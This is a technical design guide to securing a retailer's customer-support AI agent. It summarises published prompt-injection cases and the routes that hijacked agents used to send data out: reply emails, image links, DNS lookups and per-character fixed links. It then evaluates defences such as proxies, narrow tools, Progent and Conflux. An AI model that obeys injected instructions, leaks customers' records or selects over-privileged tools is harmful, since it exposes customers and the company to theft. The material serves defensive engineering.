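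Nobody can review a carrier's page while the agent is answering a ticket, so the retailer has to limit the web tools by task and by site. `fetch_page` opens only the tracking pages of the retailer's carriers. `web_search` is available only for named tasks, such as checking whether a storm has closed a depot, and returns results only from those carriers and official weather services. These limits also reduce the ways data can leak through web addresses and search queries.

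The limits must also cover links. Willison describes a page-fetching tool from Anthropic that was meant to open only addresses the user had entered or the search tool had returned. It also followed links on pages it had already opened, and a researcher used this to lead the model through a series of specially made pages. The retailer's policy layer should check every address against the approved list, including links on approved pages and the destinations of redirects.

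Often the simplest protection is to withhold text that the agent does not need. Blue41's first recommendation to banks is to keep fields such as transaction descriptions away from the assistant unless the task requires them. Banks can do this without Blue41's product. Similarly, when a customer asks about a late parcel, `get_order` can leave out the delivery note, since it does not affect the carrier's delivery date.

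### Classing the retailer's sources

The source register for the retailer's agent might look like this:

| Source | Who could have written it | Class | How the agent may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email and attachments | Anyone | External | For this ticket only, and never in an index |
| Order number, price, dispatch date, refund status | Company systems | Internal | Through `get_order`, for the verified customer |
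| Name, address, delivery note, gift message, return reason | Anyone using the customer's account | External | Only the fields that the task needs |
| Support policies | Authorised staff | Internal | In the internal index, once the owner approves them |
| Supplier manuals and outside sellers' product descriptions | The supplier or seller | External | Through a separate search |
| Reviews, forum comments and profile pages | Anyone with an account | External | Not in the internal index |
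| Staff notes on a ticket | Staff, who may paste in a customer's words | Internal, except for pasted text | With pasted text in a separate field |
| The agent's earlier replies and summaries | The model, working partly from external content | External | For the same customer's tickets only |
| Carrier's tracking page | The carrier, or anyone who can place text on its site | External | From approved addresses, as plain text |
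| Web search results | Anyone with a website | External | For named tasks and from approved sites |

This table lists the order database as both internal and external content because customers fill in some of its fields. The retailer can restrict what customers type, for example by limiting the length of a name, but this only makes an attack harder. In Positive Security's test, a payment reference was limited to 140 characters, so the testers split their text across two transfers.

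A supplier's manual is still external after staff file it, because filing does not change who wrote it. If the agent needs a fact from the manual to apply a policy, an employee can check the fact and write it into a support document. The agent's own summaries are also external, because an instruction in a customer's email may end up in a summary. The next model or employee to read the ticket could then mistake it for the company's words.

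### False statements without instructions

A page the agent is permitted to read can still contain false information. Suppose the carrier's site lists the late parcel as delivered on Tuesday because a thief at the depot entered a false scan. The agent may then tell the customer that the parcel has arrived. A filter that detects instructions would not catch this, because the page contains only an ordinary delivery status.

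The agent may not notice a contradiction even when it has the correct information. When Korn's agent faced the crafted passages, the grading model judged that it gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict in 14.9% of cases. Only about half of those judgments were correct, so the true share may be nearer 7%.

An attacker can also forge the data that an agent relies on. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes research on planted text that looks like a trusted field, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent continues with its assigned task but works from false information. In the retailer's system, a customer could word a delivery note so that it looked like a separate field showing an approved refund. This can work because a language model infers where one field ends and the next begins, rather than following strict rules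 as a database program does. Leaving out the note removes this risk for most tickets. When the agent does need the note, the code behind `issue_refund` should read the refund status directly from the database and ignore any status in the model's output.

Honest mistakes can mislead the agent in the same way. If last year's returns policy is still in the internal index, the agent may quote it as confidently as the current one, even when every control on external content works as designed. The owner named in the source register has to remove the old version when the new one takes effect.

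The agent can name the source of outside facts in its reply, so the customer knows the Friday delivery date comes from the carrier. The retailer can also require that decisions about money be based on company records. A delivery date is harder to check, because the retailer often has no date of its own to compare with the carrier's. If the tracking page is wrong, the agent will pass on the wrong date, and the retailer may not find out until the customer writes again.

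## Case reports: how data left, and controls on outgoing messages

A stranger's text can mislead a customer without any data leaving the company, as the false delivery scan did. To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to send it out. Researchers have extracted data from agents through reply emails, links and images, name lookups, and sets of fixed links. An outbound control checks anything that leaves the system, including web requests and search queries.

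The cases below are researchers' demonstrations, and none of the researchers identifies a customer whose data a criminal stole. The lack of identified victims is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because most of these methods of sending data out leave nothing unusual for the victim to notice.

### Reply emails

The simplest way for data to leave is in the emails the agent is supposed to send. The security firm Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft had presented the original as a model example. Any email to the support address started the agent. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes two emails that posed as corrections to the agent's instructions, asked for private data and gave the attacker's address as the recipient. The agent responded to one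 by sending a file that listed staff and the customer accounts they looked after, and to the other by sending dozens of customer records from the connected Salesforce database, as many as fitted in one email. Zenity knew what to ask for because the agent had revealed the names of its files and tools in an earlier test.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested it was mainly a classifier, a model meant to detect injected instructions. If so, the agent could still choose the recipient, and an attacker would only need a wording the classifier missed. Sharbat also advises companies to let only listed addresses start an agent, which a retailer with a public support address cannot do.

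Having code set the recipient would have stopped both thefts, but it does not help when the attacker is the person the agent is meant to answer. PromptArmor, another security firm, demonstrated this with a sales agent in Agent Builder, OpenAI's product for building agents with little or no programming. The agent read enquiries from a public web form, fetched the past week's contacts from Salesforce, and emailed people who had enquired. PromptArmor filled in the form, posing as a business partner under a confidentiality agreement, and the agent sent PromptArmor the confidential contacts.

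PromptArmor then switched on OpenAI's Guardrail, a filter that uses a second model to look for hostile text. At its default settings, the filter missed the message. The model in an early step of the workflow sometimes detected an injection and did not follow it, but still passed the text on unchanged, so a later step could follow it. OpenAI had already acknowledged that such workflows can be manipulated. It advises builders to use the filter and recent models, have people approve actions, and pass data between steps in fixed formats. PromptArmor objects that this leaves protection to customers who may not understand the risk.

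A dishonest shopper with a real account is in the same position as PromptArmor's false partner. The retailer therefore has to check both where a reply is going and whose data it contains, and limit which records the agent can read.

An outgoing email can also do harm without containing private data. Many chatbots will email a transcript of the conversation, including everything the visitor typed. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that an attacker can type a phishing message and have the chatbot send it, though most security teams would not treat this alone as urgent. It became more serious when the chatbot also accepted forged senders, as described earlier. The email can pass the sender checks at the victim's mail provider because the company really did send it. A company can prevent this by sending transcripts only to the verified customer's address on file and leaving out any links the visitor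 typed.

An email address can carry stolen data. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire hid an instruction in an email for Chrome's built-in AI assistant to read while helping the recipient write a reply. The assistant added a case number from the conversation to a reply address at the attacker's mailbox, and the attacker received a copy. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked the issue as one it would not fix.

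### Links and images

A web address can contain data, which the site's owner can read in the server's logs. If an agent's answer includes an image from an outside site, the reader's browser may request the image as soon as the answer appears, sending any data in the image's address to that site before anyone clicks.

Noma Security used this route in ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The attacker put instructions in the description field of a Web-to-Lead form, which turns a stranger's enquiry into a sales record. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent also followed those instructions. Willison's *ForcedLeak* shows that the attacker asked for the email addresses of sales contacts and for an image whose web address contained them.

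Salesforce let the page load images only from approved domains. One of these domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. On 8 September, Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses on the agents' output, according to Nudge Security's timeline. PromptArmor explains that Salesforce's web app now replaces any address not on the list with a placeholder when it appears in an agent's response.

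In ForcedLeak, the image request came from the employee's browser. Restricting the agent's server would not have stopped it, so the retailer also has to control how staff screens display the agent's text. Chat programs can also leak data. Slack and Telegram can fetch a link preview when a message arrives, and PromptArmor warns that this can send out the data in the link even if no one clicks it. If `escalate` posts tickets to a staff chat channel, the retailer should turn off link previews.

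An agent with a web tool can itself make the web request that leaks data. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), researchers hid instructions in a blog post and asked a test agent to summarise it. The instructions told the agent to put a confidential project code in the address of a web request to the researchers' server.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an attacker could use this route against many customers with one email. Some support systems give each ticket an email address containing a predictable number. An attacker can blind-copy a message to a hundred such addresses and reach every open ticket among them. The message tells the agent to summarise each conversation and send the summary out in a web request. Random ticket numbers make the addresses harder to guess, but accepting mail on a ticket only from its verified customer is more reliable.

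### Name lookups

Before a computer can contact a website, it must look up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), which can pass the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read data that an agent has put at the front of the site's name, even if the computer never opens the page.

Zenity's SalesBleed attack used DNS and got past the address control Salesforce had tightened after ForcedLeak. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the findings, which Zenity published on 24 September. The attacker again wrote instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, and an agent read them during its normal work. The attacker did not have to log in, and no employee had to click on anything. The agent then sent out company names and deal sizes. Zenity says the attacker could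 have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished closing the gap in its address control on 18 August. A year earlier, ForcedLeak had begun with the same kind of form and sent data out by a different route. Salesforce had blocked that route, but text from strangers still reached an agent that could query the customer database, so an attacker needed only to find another way to send data out.

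OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that Capsule Security also got into Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms. Both companies have issued patches. The entry also claims that exploitation happened in practice, but its text is AI-generated and the claim alone is not enough to establish that data was stolen.

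Ayoub and De Ceukelaire explain how a DNS lookup could expose one of the company's own login codes. In their example, a company has registered its account on the social network X with its support address. The attacker sends the agent a short forged email, with nothing obviously hostile in it, about how to handle the next message from X. The attacker then requests a password reset, and X sends a genuine code to the support address. The agent looks up a site name containing the code, and the attacker reads the code in the DNS records. Checking outgoing replies would not catch this, because the agent never puts the code in a reply. The company should keep messages containing login codes out of the agent's inbox.

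### Fixed links

An agent that is banned from adding data to web addresses can still choose which addresses to open. Radware, a security company, showed in an attack called ShadowLeak that a single email could make ChatGPT's research agent add data from a user's Gmail to a link. OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

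Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the firm got around this rule. The attacker's email contained a separate link for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen data. The user only had to ask ChatGPT for help with Gmail. Radware says the method would also work with other connected services, such as Outlook and Google Drive. It reported the attack on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published its findings in January 2026.

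If an attacker can tell which of *k* links the agent opened, each request carries log₂(*k*) bits, and *n* requests in a known order carry *n* × log₂(*k*) bits. With ten links, one request carries about 3.32 bits and six requests carry about 19.9. Those six requests can form 10⁶ sequences, one for every six-digit code.

| Links and requests | Messages the attacker can distinguish | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|
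| 2 links, 1 request | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 links, 3 requests | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 links, 6 requests, no link used twice | 151,200 | 17.2 |
| 10 links, 6 requests | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 60 links, one for each digit in each position, 6 requests | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Even one bit can matter, for example if it tells a violent former partner whether someone has moved.

Limiting the number of requests reduces how much data can leak. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that could send only ten characters per prompt, because ChatGPT would open no more than ten addresses. If the limit is three requests and there are ten links, the attacker learns half of a six-digit code. That leaves 1,000 possibilities, so three guesses succeed 0.3% of the time. But the attacker can collect the other half by sending more emails, unless the code has expired.

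A system can also refuse to open the same link twice. An attacker with ten links, one for each digit, then can't spell out a code that repeats a digit, as about 85% of six-digit codes do. Radware's attack could already get around this by using a separate set of ten links for each position. A six-digit code then requires 60 links, but none is opened twice, and the requests can arrive in any order.

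The calculation assumes that the attacker can see which links the agent opens. If every permitted address belongs to the retailer or one of its carriers, an outsider who cannot read their logs learns nothing from the agent's choice.

### OpenAI's check on web addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains Safe Url, the check that ChatGPT uses before it opens an address automatically. OpenAI runs a crawler that collects public web addresses without access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already recorded the exact address, ChatGPT may open it automatically. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks what to do. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it.

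OpenAI considered approving whole domains instead, but trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, and users might learn to click through them. Safe Url has a drawback too. ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, according to OpenAI's help pages.

The check makes it hard to put new data into an address, but an attacker can still spell out data by having the agent request pages already in the index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that someone with a large website may already have 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. The blog post adds that thousands of pages could stand for whole words. With 4,096 pages, each request would carry 12 bits. The post suggests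 storing pages for a few minutes or refusing repeat visits to slow the leak.

The retailer should not copy Safe Url unchanged. ChatGPT appears to treat any address the user typed as safe for that conversation, according to Embrace The Red. In support work, the user may be the attacker, so this rule has the same weakness as asking the user for consent. The retailer's short list of approved sites is simpler, although it would be too restrictive for ChatGPT.

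OpenAI's experience also shows why one component should make all web requests. Embrace The Red reports that the company's earlier link check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. If each of the retailer's tools had its own check, a developer could similarly leave the check out of a new tool.

### Warnings in the prompt compared with blocking in code

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions that tell a model to ignore hostile text with code that blocks its web requests. The researchers, who work at eBay, placed a secret in the context of a small model with seven billion parameters. They then asked the model to summarise a web page whose text, title, description or links contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server. They judged the attack by counting the requests that reached the server rather than by the agent's answer.

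The agent leaked data in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those runs, its reply looked harmless. A retailer that tested its agent only by reading replies would have missed most of the leaks. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent sent nothing to the server.

Half of the attacks asked the agent to send the secret in four pieces. Data left in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when the attack sent it all at once. But the pieces were harder to recognise. The first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7%. A filter that examines each request separately is therefore poor protection against an attacker who splits up the data.

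The team then tested defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---:|
| None | 30 |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 20 |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 |
| List of approved domains | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0 |

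The tags had no effect on their own, and adding them to the warning made a difference of only three runs, which could be chance. The list of approved domains didn't reduce the agent's attempts to send the secret. It tried in all 30 runs, but the code blocked every attempt, which prevented this particular harm.

This perfect score is expected, because the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list. The list would fail if the attacker bought an expired domain that was still on it, as in ForcedLeak. The results for the last two filters are harder to interpret. With the filter for random-looking strings switched on, the agent made no attempt to send data. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings, but a filter should not change a model's behaviour if the model has no information about it.

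The test also favoured the attacker, because the model had minimal instructions and could see the secret directly. Larger commercial models may resist more of these attacks, although Lan and colleagues argue that better instruction-following could make them more vulnerable. The experiment covered only web requests, so it does not show whether the defences would stop a name lookup.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) shows that leaks depend heavily on how a warning is worded. A rule against revealing confidential data "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero. With a rule that named specific behaviours but left out the general clause, the rate was 48.8%. The retailer should use the broad rule, which takes almost no effort to add, but an attacker can still look for a request to which the model does not apply it. The researchers also found no leaks in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product, while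 a model accessed through OpenAI's API leaked in up to 100% of trials. They could not identify the cause, but the difference means that results for a bare model may not apply to a finished product.

### Controls on the retailer's emails

The policy layer can apply these rules whenever the model calls `send_reply`:

1. The code sets the recipient to the address on file, so the tool has no fields for a recipient, copy, blind copy or reply-to address that the model could fill in.
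2. The code uses a template for common answers and fills in dates and order numbers from company records or the carrier's page. Other replies are in plain text, with no attachments and no quoted copy of the customer's email.
3. The model chooses links by name, such as "returns page", and the code inserts the approved address. It blocks a draft that contains any other web address.
4. The code removes all images that a mail program would have to fetch from a server.
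5. The code looks for order numbers, tracking numbers, and email and postal addresses in the draft. It checks that each belongs to the verified customer and blocks the message if one does not.
6. The code limits the length of each reply and the number that the system sends.

A ticket without a verified customer needs a separate rule, because the person who receives the answer may never have written to the retailer. The code should send a fixed message that contains the policy and the invitation to log in, with none of the sender's words. It should also limit how many of these messages it sends to one address, so that an attacker cannot use the retailer to flood someone's inbox.

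Plain text does not remove every link, because many mail programs make anything that looks like a web address clickable, including a bare domain name. The code has to look for those as well. Phone numbers, email addresses and bank details need approved lists too, because a scammer can ask the customer to call instead of click. The code should build any tracking link from the order record. Every entry on an approved list needs an owner at the company who removes it before a domain expires or a carrier changes its site.

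The ownership check would catch a reply containing another customer's order number only if the number appeared in its usual form. A hijacked agent could evade the check by spelling the number out in words or splitting it between two replies. The check can also block a legitimate reply, for example when a customer asks about a gift that someone else ordered. Staff can review blocked replies, but preventing the agent from reading other customers' records protects better against disguised data.

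Length limits reduce how much data one successful attack can take. Sharbat estimates that the Copilot Studio agent could leak about 100 rows of data at a time. A 1,500-character limit would leave room for 15 records of 100 characters each. The retailer might also allow one automatic reply per incoming email and five per account each day. A system-wide limit helps if an attacker uses many accounts. When the day's total reaches 1.5 times the normal number, the code could pause automatic sending until an employee has checked the cause.

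### Controls on web access, incoming mail and staff screens

All web traffic from the agent should pass through a restricted proxy, a server that makes approved requests on its behalf. The machine running the agent should have no other internet access and should not be able to look up external domain names. The proxy must check the full address of every request and redirect before it looks up the domain name, because the lookup itself can reveal data.

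Code can build the web addresses, so the model does not need to write any. If a parcel is late, the model can give `fetch_page` the order number, and the tool can check that the order belongs to the verified customer and build the carrier's tracking address. The carrier receives a tracking number it already has. An instruction on the tracking page cannot send the agent to another site, because the tool accepts only an order number.

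Search queries can be restricted in the same way. The code takes the carrier and depot region from the order, and the model chooses a reason for the delay from a short list, such as a storm or a strike. The query contains no name, address, email or order number. If the list has four reasons, the model's choice carries only two bits of information. An attacker who has planted text on a web page normally can't see the query, although the search company can.

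The support inbox should receive only messages from customers. The retailer should register its accounts with other companies under a different address, in a mailbox that the agent cannot read. Its mail server should also divert password resets, login codes and other automated mail that still arrives at the support address. The server will miss some of these messages, so moving the accounts is safer than diverting the mail.

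In ForcedLeak, data left through an employee's browser, which the proxy does not cover. Staff screens should therefore show the agent's output and customers' messages as plain text, without loading images or previews. The code should apply the same link rules to `escalate` as to `send_reply`.

These controls cannot catch every harmful sentence in an email to the right customer. If a hostile page hijacks the agent, the agent might ask the customer to reply with a card number, in an email that contains no link or private data. Templates prevent this when the code supplies every word except the values from company records or the carrier. The late-parcel reply can use a template because it needs only an apology and a date whose format the code has checked.

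## Design analysis: limiting what each tool can do

If the agent's tools cannot retrieve another customer's order, a hijacked agent cannot leak that order by disguising it to get past the check on outgoing replies. Limiting the tools applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for every program and user of a system.

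### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company let it write to any file there, including the billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

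The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use the object named in it. Users would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, so a user with no access to the billing file would have no ticket for it to give.

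A support agent has the same weakness as the compiler if its order tool can read every order and the model supplies the customer number. An attacker can then see another customer's orders by getting the model to supply that customer's number.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at DEF CON 34, reports the same fault in two agents that employees were using, one for help with IT and security and the other for software development. The agents acted through service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person and had more rights than the employee making the request. During a month of test attacks, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data in Slack threads with several participants. An agent also posted a phishing message to a channel that all staff could read. The poster's abstract does not report how many attempts failed.

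### Broad and narrow versions of the same tool

The retailer can remove most of this risk by changing what the model is able to ask for:

| Job | Broad tool | Narrow tool | What a hijacked agent can still do with the narrow tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | `get_order(customer_id)` | `get_my_orders()` | Read the verified customer's own orders |
| Documents | `search_docs(query, folder)` | `search_docs(query)`, limited to documents this customer may read | Quote a real policy misleadingly |
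| Refunds | `issue_refund(account, amount)` | `issue_refund(order, reason)`, with the amount and payment method taken from company records | Request an undeserved refund on the customer's own order |
| Email | `send_reply(to, cc, subject, body)` | `send_reply(body)` | Send misleading words to the verified customer |

`get_order(customer_id)` lets the model choose the customer. `get_my_orders()` takes no customer argument because its code gets the account number from the session, the server's record of the current ticket. The retailer's `get_order` should also get the account number from the session, whatever the tool is called.

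Code can also keep real order numbers out of later tool calls. `get_my_orders()` can label the customer's orders A, B and C, and the other tools can accept only those labels. The code then looks up each label's order for the current support ticket. This comes close to Hardy's tickets, because the model cannot refer to an order that the code has not already given it.

### Credentials and database rules

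The tools need credentials, which are secrets that a program presents to show what it may do. A single permanent credential would have to cover every customer. The policy layer can instead issue a new one for each ticket that works for only one account and expires after a few minutes. The tools hold this credential and keep it out of the model's context, because Beede's test attacks got an agent to reveal part of a service account's credentials.

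Beede also found that access to GitHub, a site for storing code, continued after a user had disconnected it. A short expiry limits such leftover access if the service checks the expiry on every use and no program renews the credential automatically. The retailer should test this by closing a ticket and then trying the ticket's old credential.

The database can enforce the customer limit as well. Many databases support row-level security, which hides rows that a session isn't allowed to read. The policy layer opens the session with the ticket's account number, and the database filters every query by that number. If a developer forgets the account check in a new tool, a query for all orders still returns only this customer's. Two common mistakes undo the protection. One is running the tools under an administrator account, which usually bypasses the filter. The other is failing to reset the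 account number for each ticket, since programs reuse database connections to save time.

Tools that read data should have different credentials from tools that change it, so that a flaw in the order search cannot cause a payout. The policy layer can also withhold `issue_refund` until company records show that an order might qualify. For example, the agent would not have the tool on the second day of a delay.

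Leaving the choice of tool to the model is less reliable. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a way to test this. Each case gives an agent six tools that can all complete the task, three of which have more privilege than it requires. The test counts how often the agent uses one of these three, either immediately or after a less powerful tool returns an error. The retailer could run the same test on its own agent, but the problem does not arise if the agent has no over-privileged tools. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), most work on agents enforces least privilege outside the model.

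### Checking arguments

A narrow tool can still fail if its code mishandles an argument. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire used such a flaw to get a false discount offer to an agent. The agent took an offer number from the customer and passed it to the company's servers, which treated it as part of a file path. The researchers uploaded their offer as a profile picture, then gave the agent the path to that file instead of a number.

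The code should therefore apply three checks to an offer number. It rejects any value that doesn't exactly match the expected format, such as three letters, a hyphen and four digits, instead of trying to repair it. It looks the number up as a key in the offers table and never uses it to build a file path or web address. Finally, it checks that the customer is allowed to use the offer. The format check would have stopped the researchers' path, but it would not stop a customer from entering the number of somebody else's offer.

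### Progent: rules about tool calls

As tools multiply, checks scattered through their code become hard to review. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the rules in a separate policy. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions on the arguments. For a refund tool that lets the model propose an amount, a rule might be:

```
allow issue_refund when amount <= 50 and reason in ["late", "damaged"]
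```

Progent checks each call against the "forbid" rules, then against the "allow" rules, and blocks it if no rule matches. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining the refusal and can try another way to complete the task. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare the old and new policies. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*. Any change that allows a new call needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. For example, lowering the refund limit from $50 to $20 takes effect automatically, but raising it to $80 needs approval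 because it would allow a $60 refund that the old policy blocks.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work while reading text that contains attacks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other kinds of agent, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every proposed policy expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was zero, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

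Shi and colleagues report that, with limits on their tools, agents on AgentDojo completed as many tasks as before or slightly fewer, depending on the model. Agents completed more tasks when the policy was updated during the task than when the first policy stayed fixed, although the fixed policy already cut attack success to 2.5%. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through because it ignored the arguments passed to each tool. Under that defence, an agent that needs to send one email gets either no email tool or one that can write to anybody.

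These results do not carry over directly to customer support, because Progent can safely derive a policy from the user's request only if the user is honest. In support, the request is the customer's email, so a dishonest customer could influence the policy. The retailer should instead have staff write a fixed policy for each kind of ticket. Progent supports fixed policies, and a generated policy cannot permit a call that a fixed one forbids.

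*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its hand-written policies, and that hostile tool results may lead the model to loosen them. The solver detects any loosening, but that helps only if the approver rejects the change. Progent also does not cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, or attacks that use tool calls the task needs. For example, a customer who lies about a damaged item asks for a refund that the rule above allows.

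### Conflux: rules about who influenced the call

Progent's rules do not depend on whose text led to a tool call. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a system that records everyone whose text influenced an action and allows the action only if all of them have permission for it. If *P(u)* is the set of actions that person *u* may take, an agent influenced by a customer and a carrier may take only the actions in *P*(customer) ∩ *P*(carrier). Reading another person's text can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the system does not know who wrote something the agent has read, it blocks the action.

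One argument is that no defence can guarantee that the agent acts only on authorised requests by examining text alone. Suppose a manager and a stranger send identical messages approving a refund, but only the manager is allowed to approve refunds. A defence that checks only the text has to treat both messages the same way, so it either refuses the manager or obeys the stranger. It needs a record of who wrote each message, and that record has to come from outside the model.

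Applied strictly, the rule would block some of the retailer's ordinary work. By the fifth day of a delay, the customer is due a refund of the delivery charge. If the agent has read the carrier's tracking page, the carrier has influenced the refund without having permission to grant one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order in which an agent reads. The agent could decide on the refund using the retailer's own delivery records before it opened the carrier's page. Customers would also need a permission, since they cannot normally issue refunds. The retailer could define an action such as "request a refund under the policy" and permit customers to take it.

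Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents unauthorised actions, but only if the record of influences is complete. For example, an attacker who controls a mail gateway could influence the agent without writing anything, by delivering one honest message and holding back another. The rule covers only kinds of action, so amounts and recipients need separate checks. The proof does not cover messages, so the retailer still depends on its outbound controls for `send_reply`.

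The evidence on completed tasks comes from 351 constructed cases with no language model involved. In 208 of them, the task could be completed safely, and in 48 an attack would succeed if nothing stopped it:

| Whose permission the system checks | Safe tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the person making the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the text | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
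| Everyone who did write it, according to authenticated records | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The cautious version refused 35 safe tasks, or 16.8%, because it counted people who could have written something but had not. Accurate records eliminated these refusals. The cases cannot show how a real agent would cope with refusals, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many tasks a working agent would complete. They also ran AgentDojo, but those runs only involved reading data, so they did not test whether Conflux blocks harmful actions.

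### The most a hijacked agent can refund

Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of one call, so a $50 limit on its own would allow a thousand refunds of $50. The refund service therefore has to keep count. Suppose it allows at most $50 per refund, one refund per account per month, and $2,000 in total per day. If an attacker's text controls the agent on tickets from *n* accounts in one day, and none of them has had a refund that month, the largest loss is:

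**min($50 × *n*, $2,000)**

One account can cost the retailer $50, and the budget runs out at 40 accounts. The table compares this with weaker limits, assuming that the model proposes the amount:

| Limits in force | One hijacked ticket | 10,000 hijacked tickets, each from a different account |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| $50 per refund | No fixed limit, since the agent can repeat the call | No fixed limit |
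| $50 per refund and one refund per account per month | $50 | $500,000 |
| The same, with a daily budget of $2,000 | $50 | $2,000 |

If the tool's only limit were what each customer had paid, and the 10,000 customers had paid $80 each, the retailer could still lose $800,000 in a day, 400 times as much as with the budget. Over 30 days, the budget limits the loss to $60,000, and an attacker would need 1,200 accounts to reach it. Each account would also need a real purchase, because refunds go back to the original payment method.

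The limits hold only if the code counts refunds correctly. If the budget resets at midnight, an attacker can take $2,000 just before and $2,000 just after, so the limit should apply to the total for the previous 24 hours. Two $50 requests that arrive together might both succeed when only $50 is left, unless the database checks the balance and deducts the refund in a single step. If the payment company's reply gets lost and the tool tries again, a unique reference for each refund prevents a second payment.

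These limits would also have contained another of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's attacks. They wrote an email that included what looked like a quoted reply from the company's support staff. The support software displayed the quotation as a genuine staff message, and the agent took it as approval, which led to a $4,200 refund. The retailer's $50 check would have blocked that refund. If the attackers had split it into 84 refunds of $50, only the first would have gone through. Refunds over $50 need an approval that a staff member has recorded in a company system, where the refund code can check it.

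The daily budget also restricts legitimate refunds. It covers only 40 refunds of $50, enough for 0.4% of the day's 10,000 emails, or 400 refunds of $5 delivery charges. An attacker with 40 accounts could use up the budget and delay everyone else's refunds. Once it runs out, the agent should pass refund requests to staff instead of refusing them. A separate budget for delivery charges would let those small refunds continue after the main budget runs out.

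### What narrow tools cost

Narrow tools are not worth using if they leave the agent unable to answer ordinary questions. The tests of Progent and Conflux suggest that whether they do depends more on how precise the limits are than on how strict they are. Agents completed fewer tasks when whole tools were removed than when only the tools' arguments were restricted, and fewer when authorship was guessed than when it was recorded. Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than those using lists of permissions, because one mechanism replaced several. However, his company sold a capability system, and its users were not customers with unpredictable questions.

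Neither set of tests measures how many support requests need more than one customer's records. The retailer can estimate this by having staff review 300 random past tickets and note which ones they could not have answered from the sender's own account and the support documents. If they found none, the retailer could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 1%. At 10,000 emails a day, that could still mean up to 100 tickets a day for staff.

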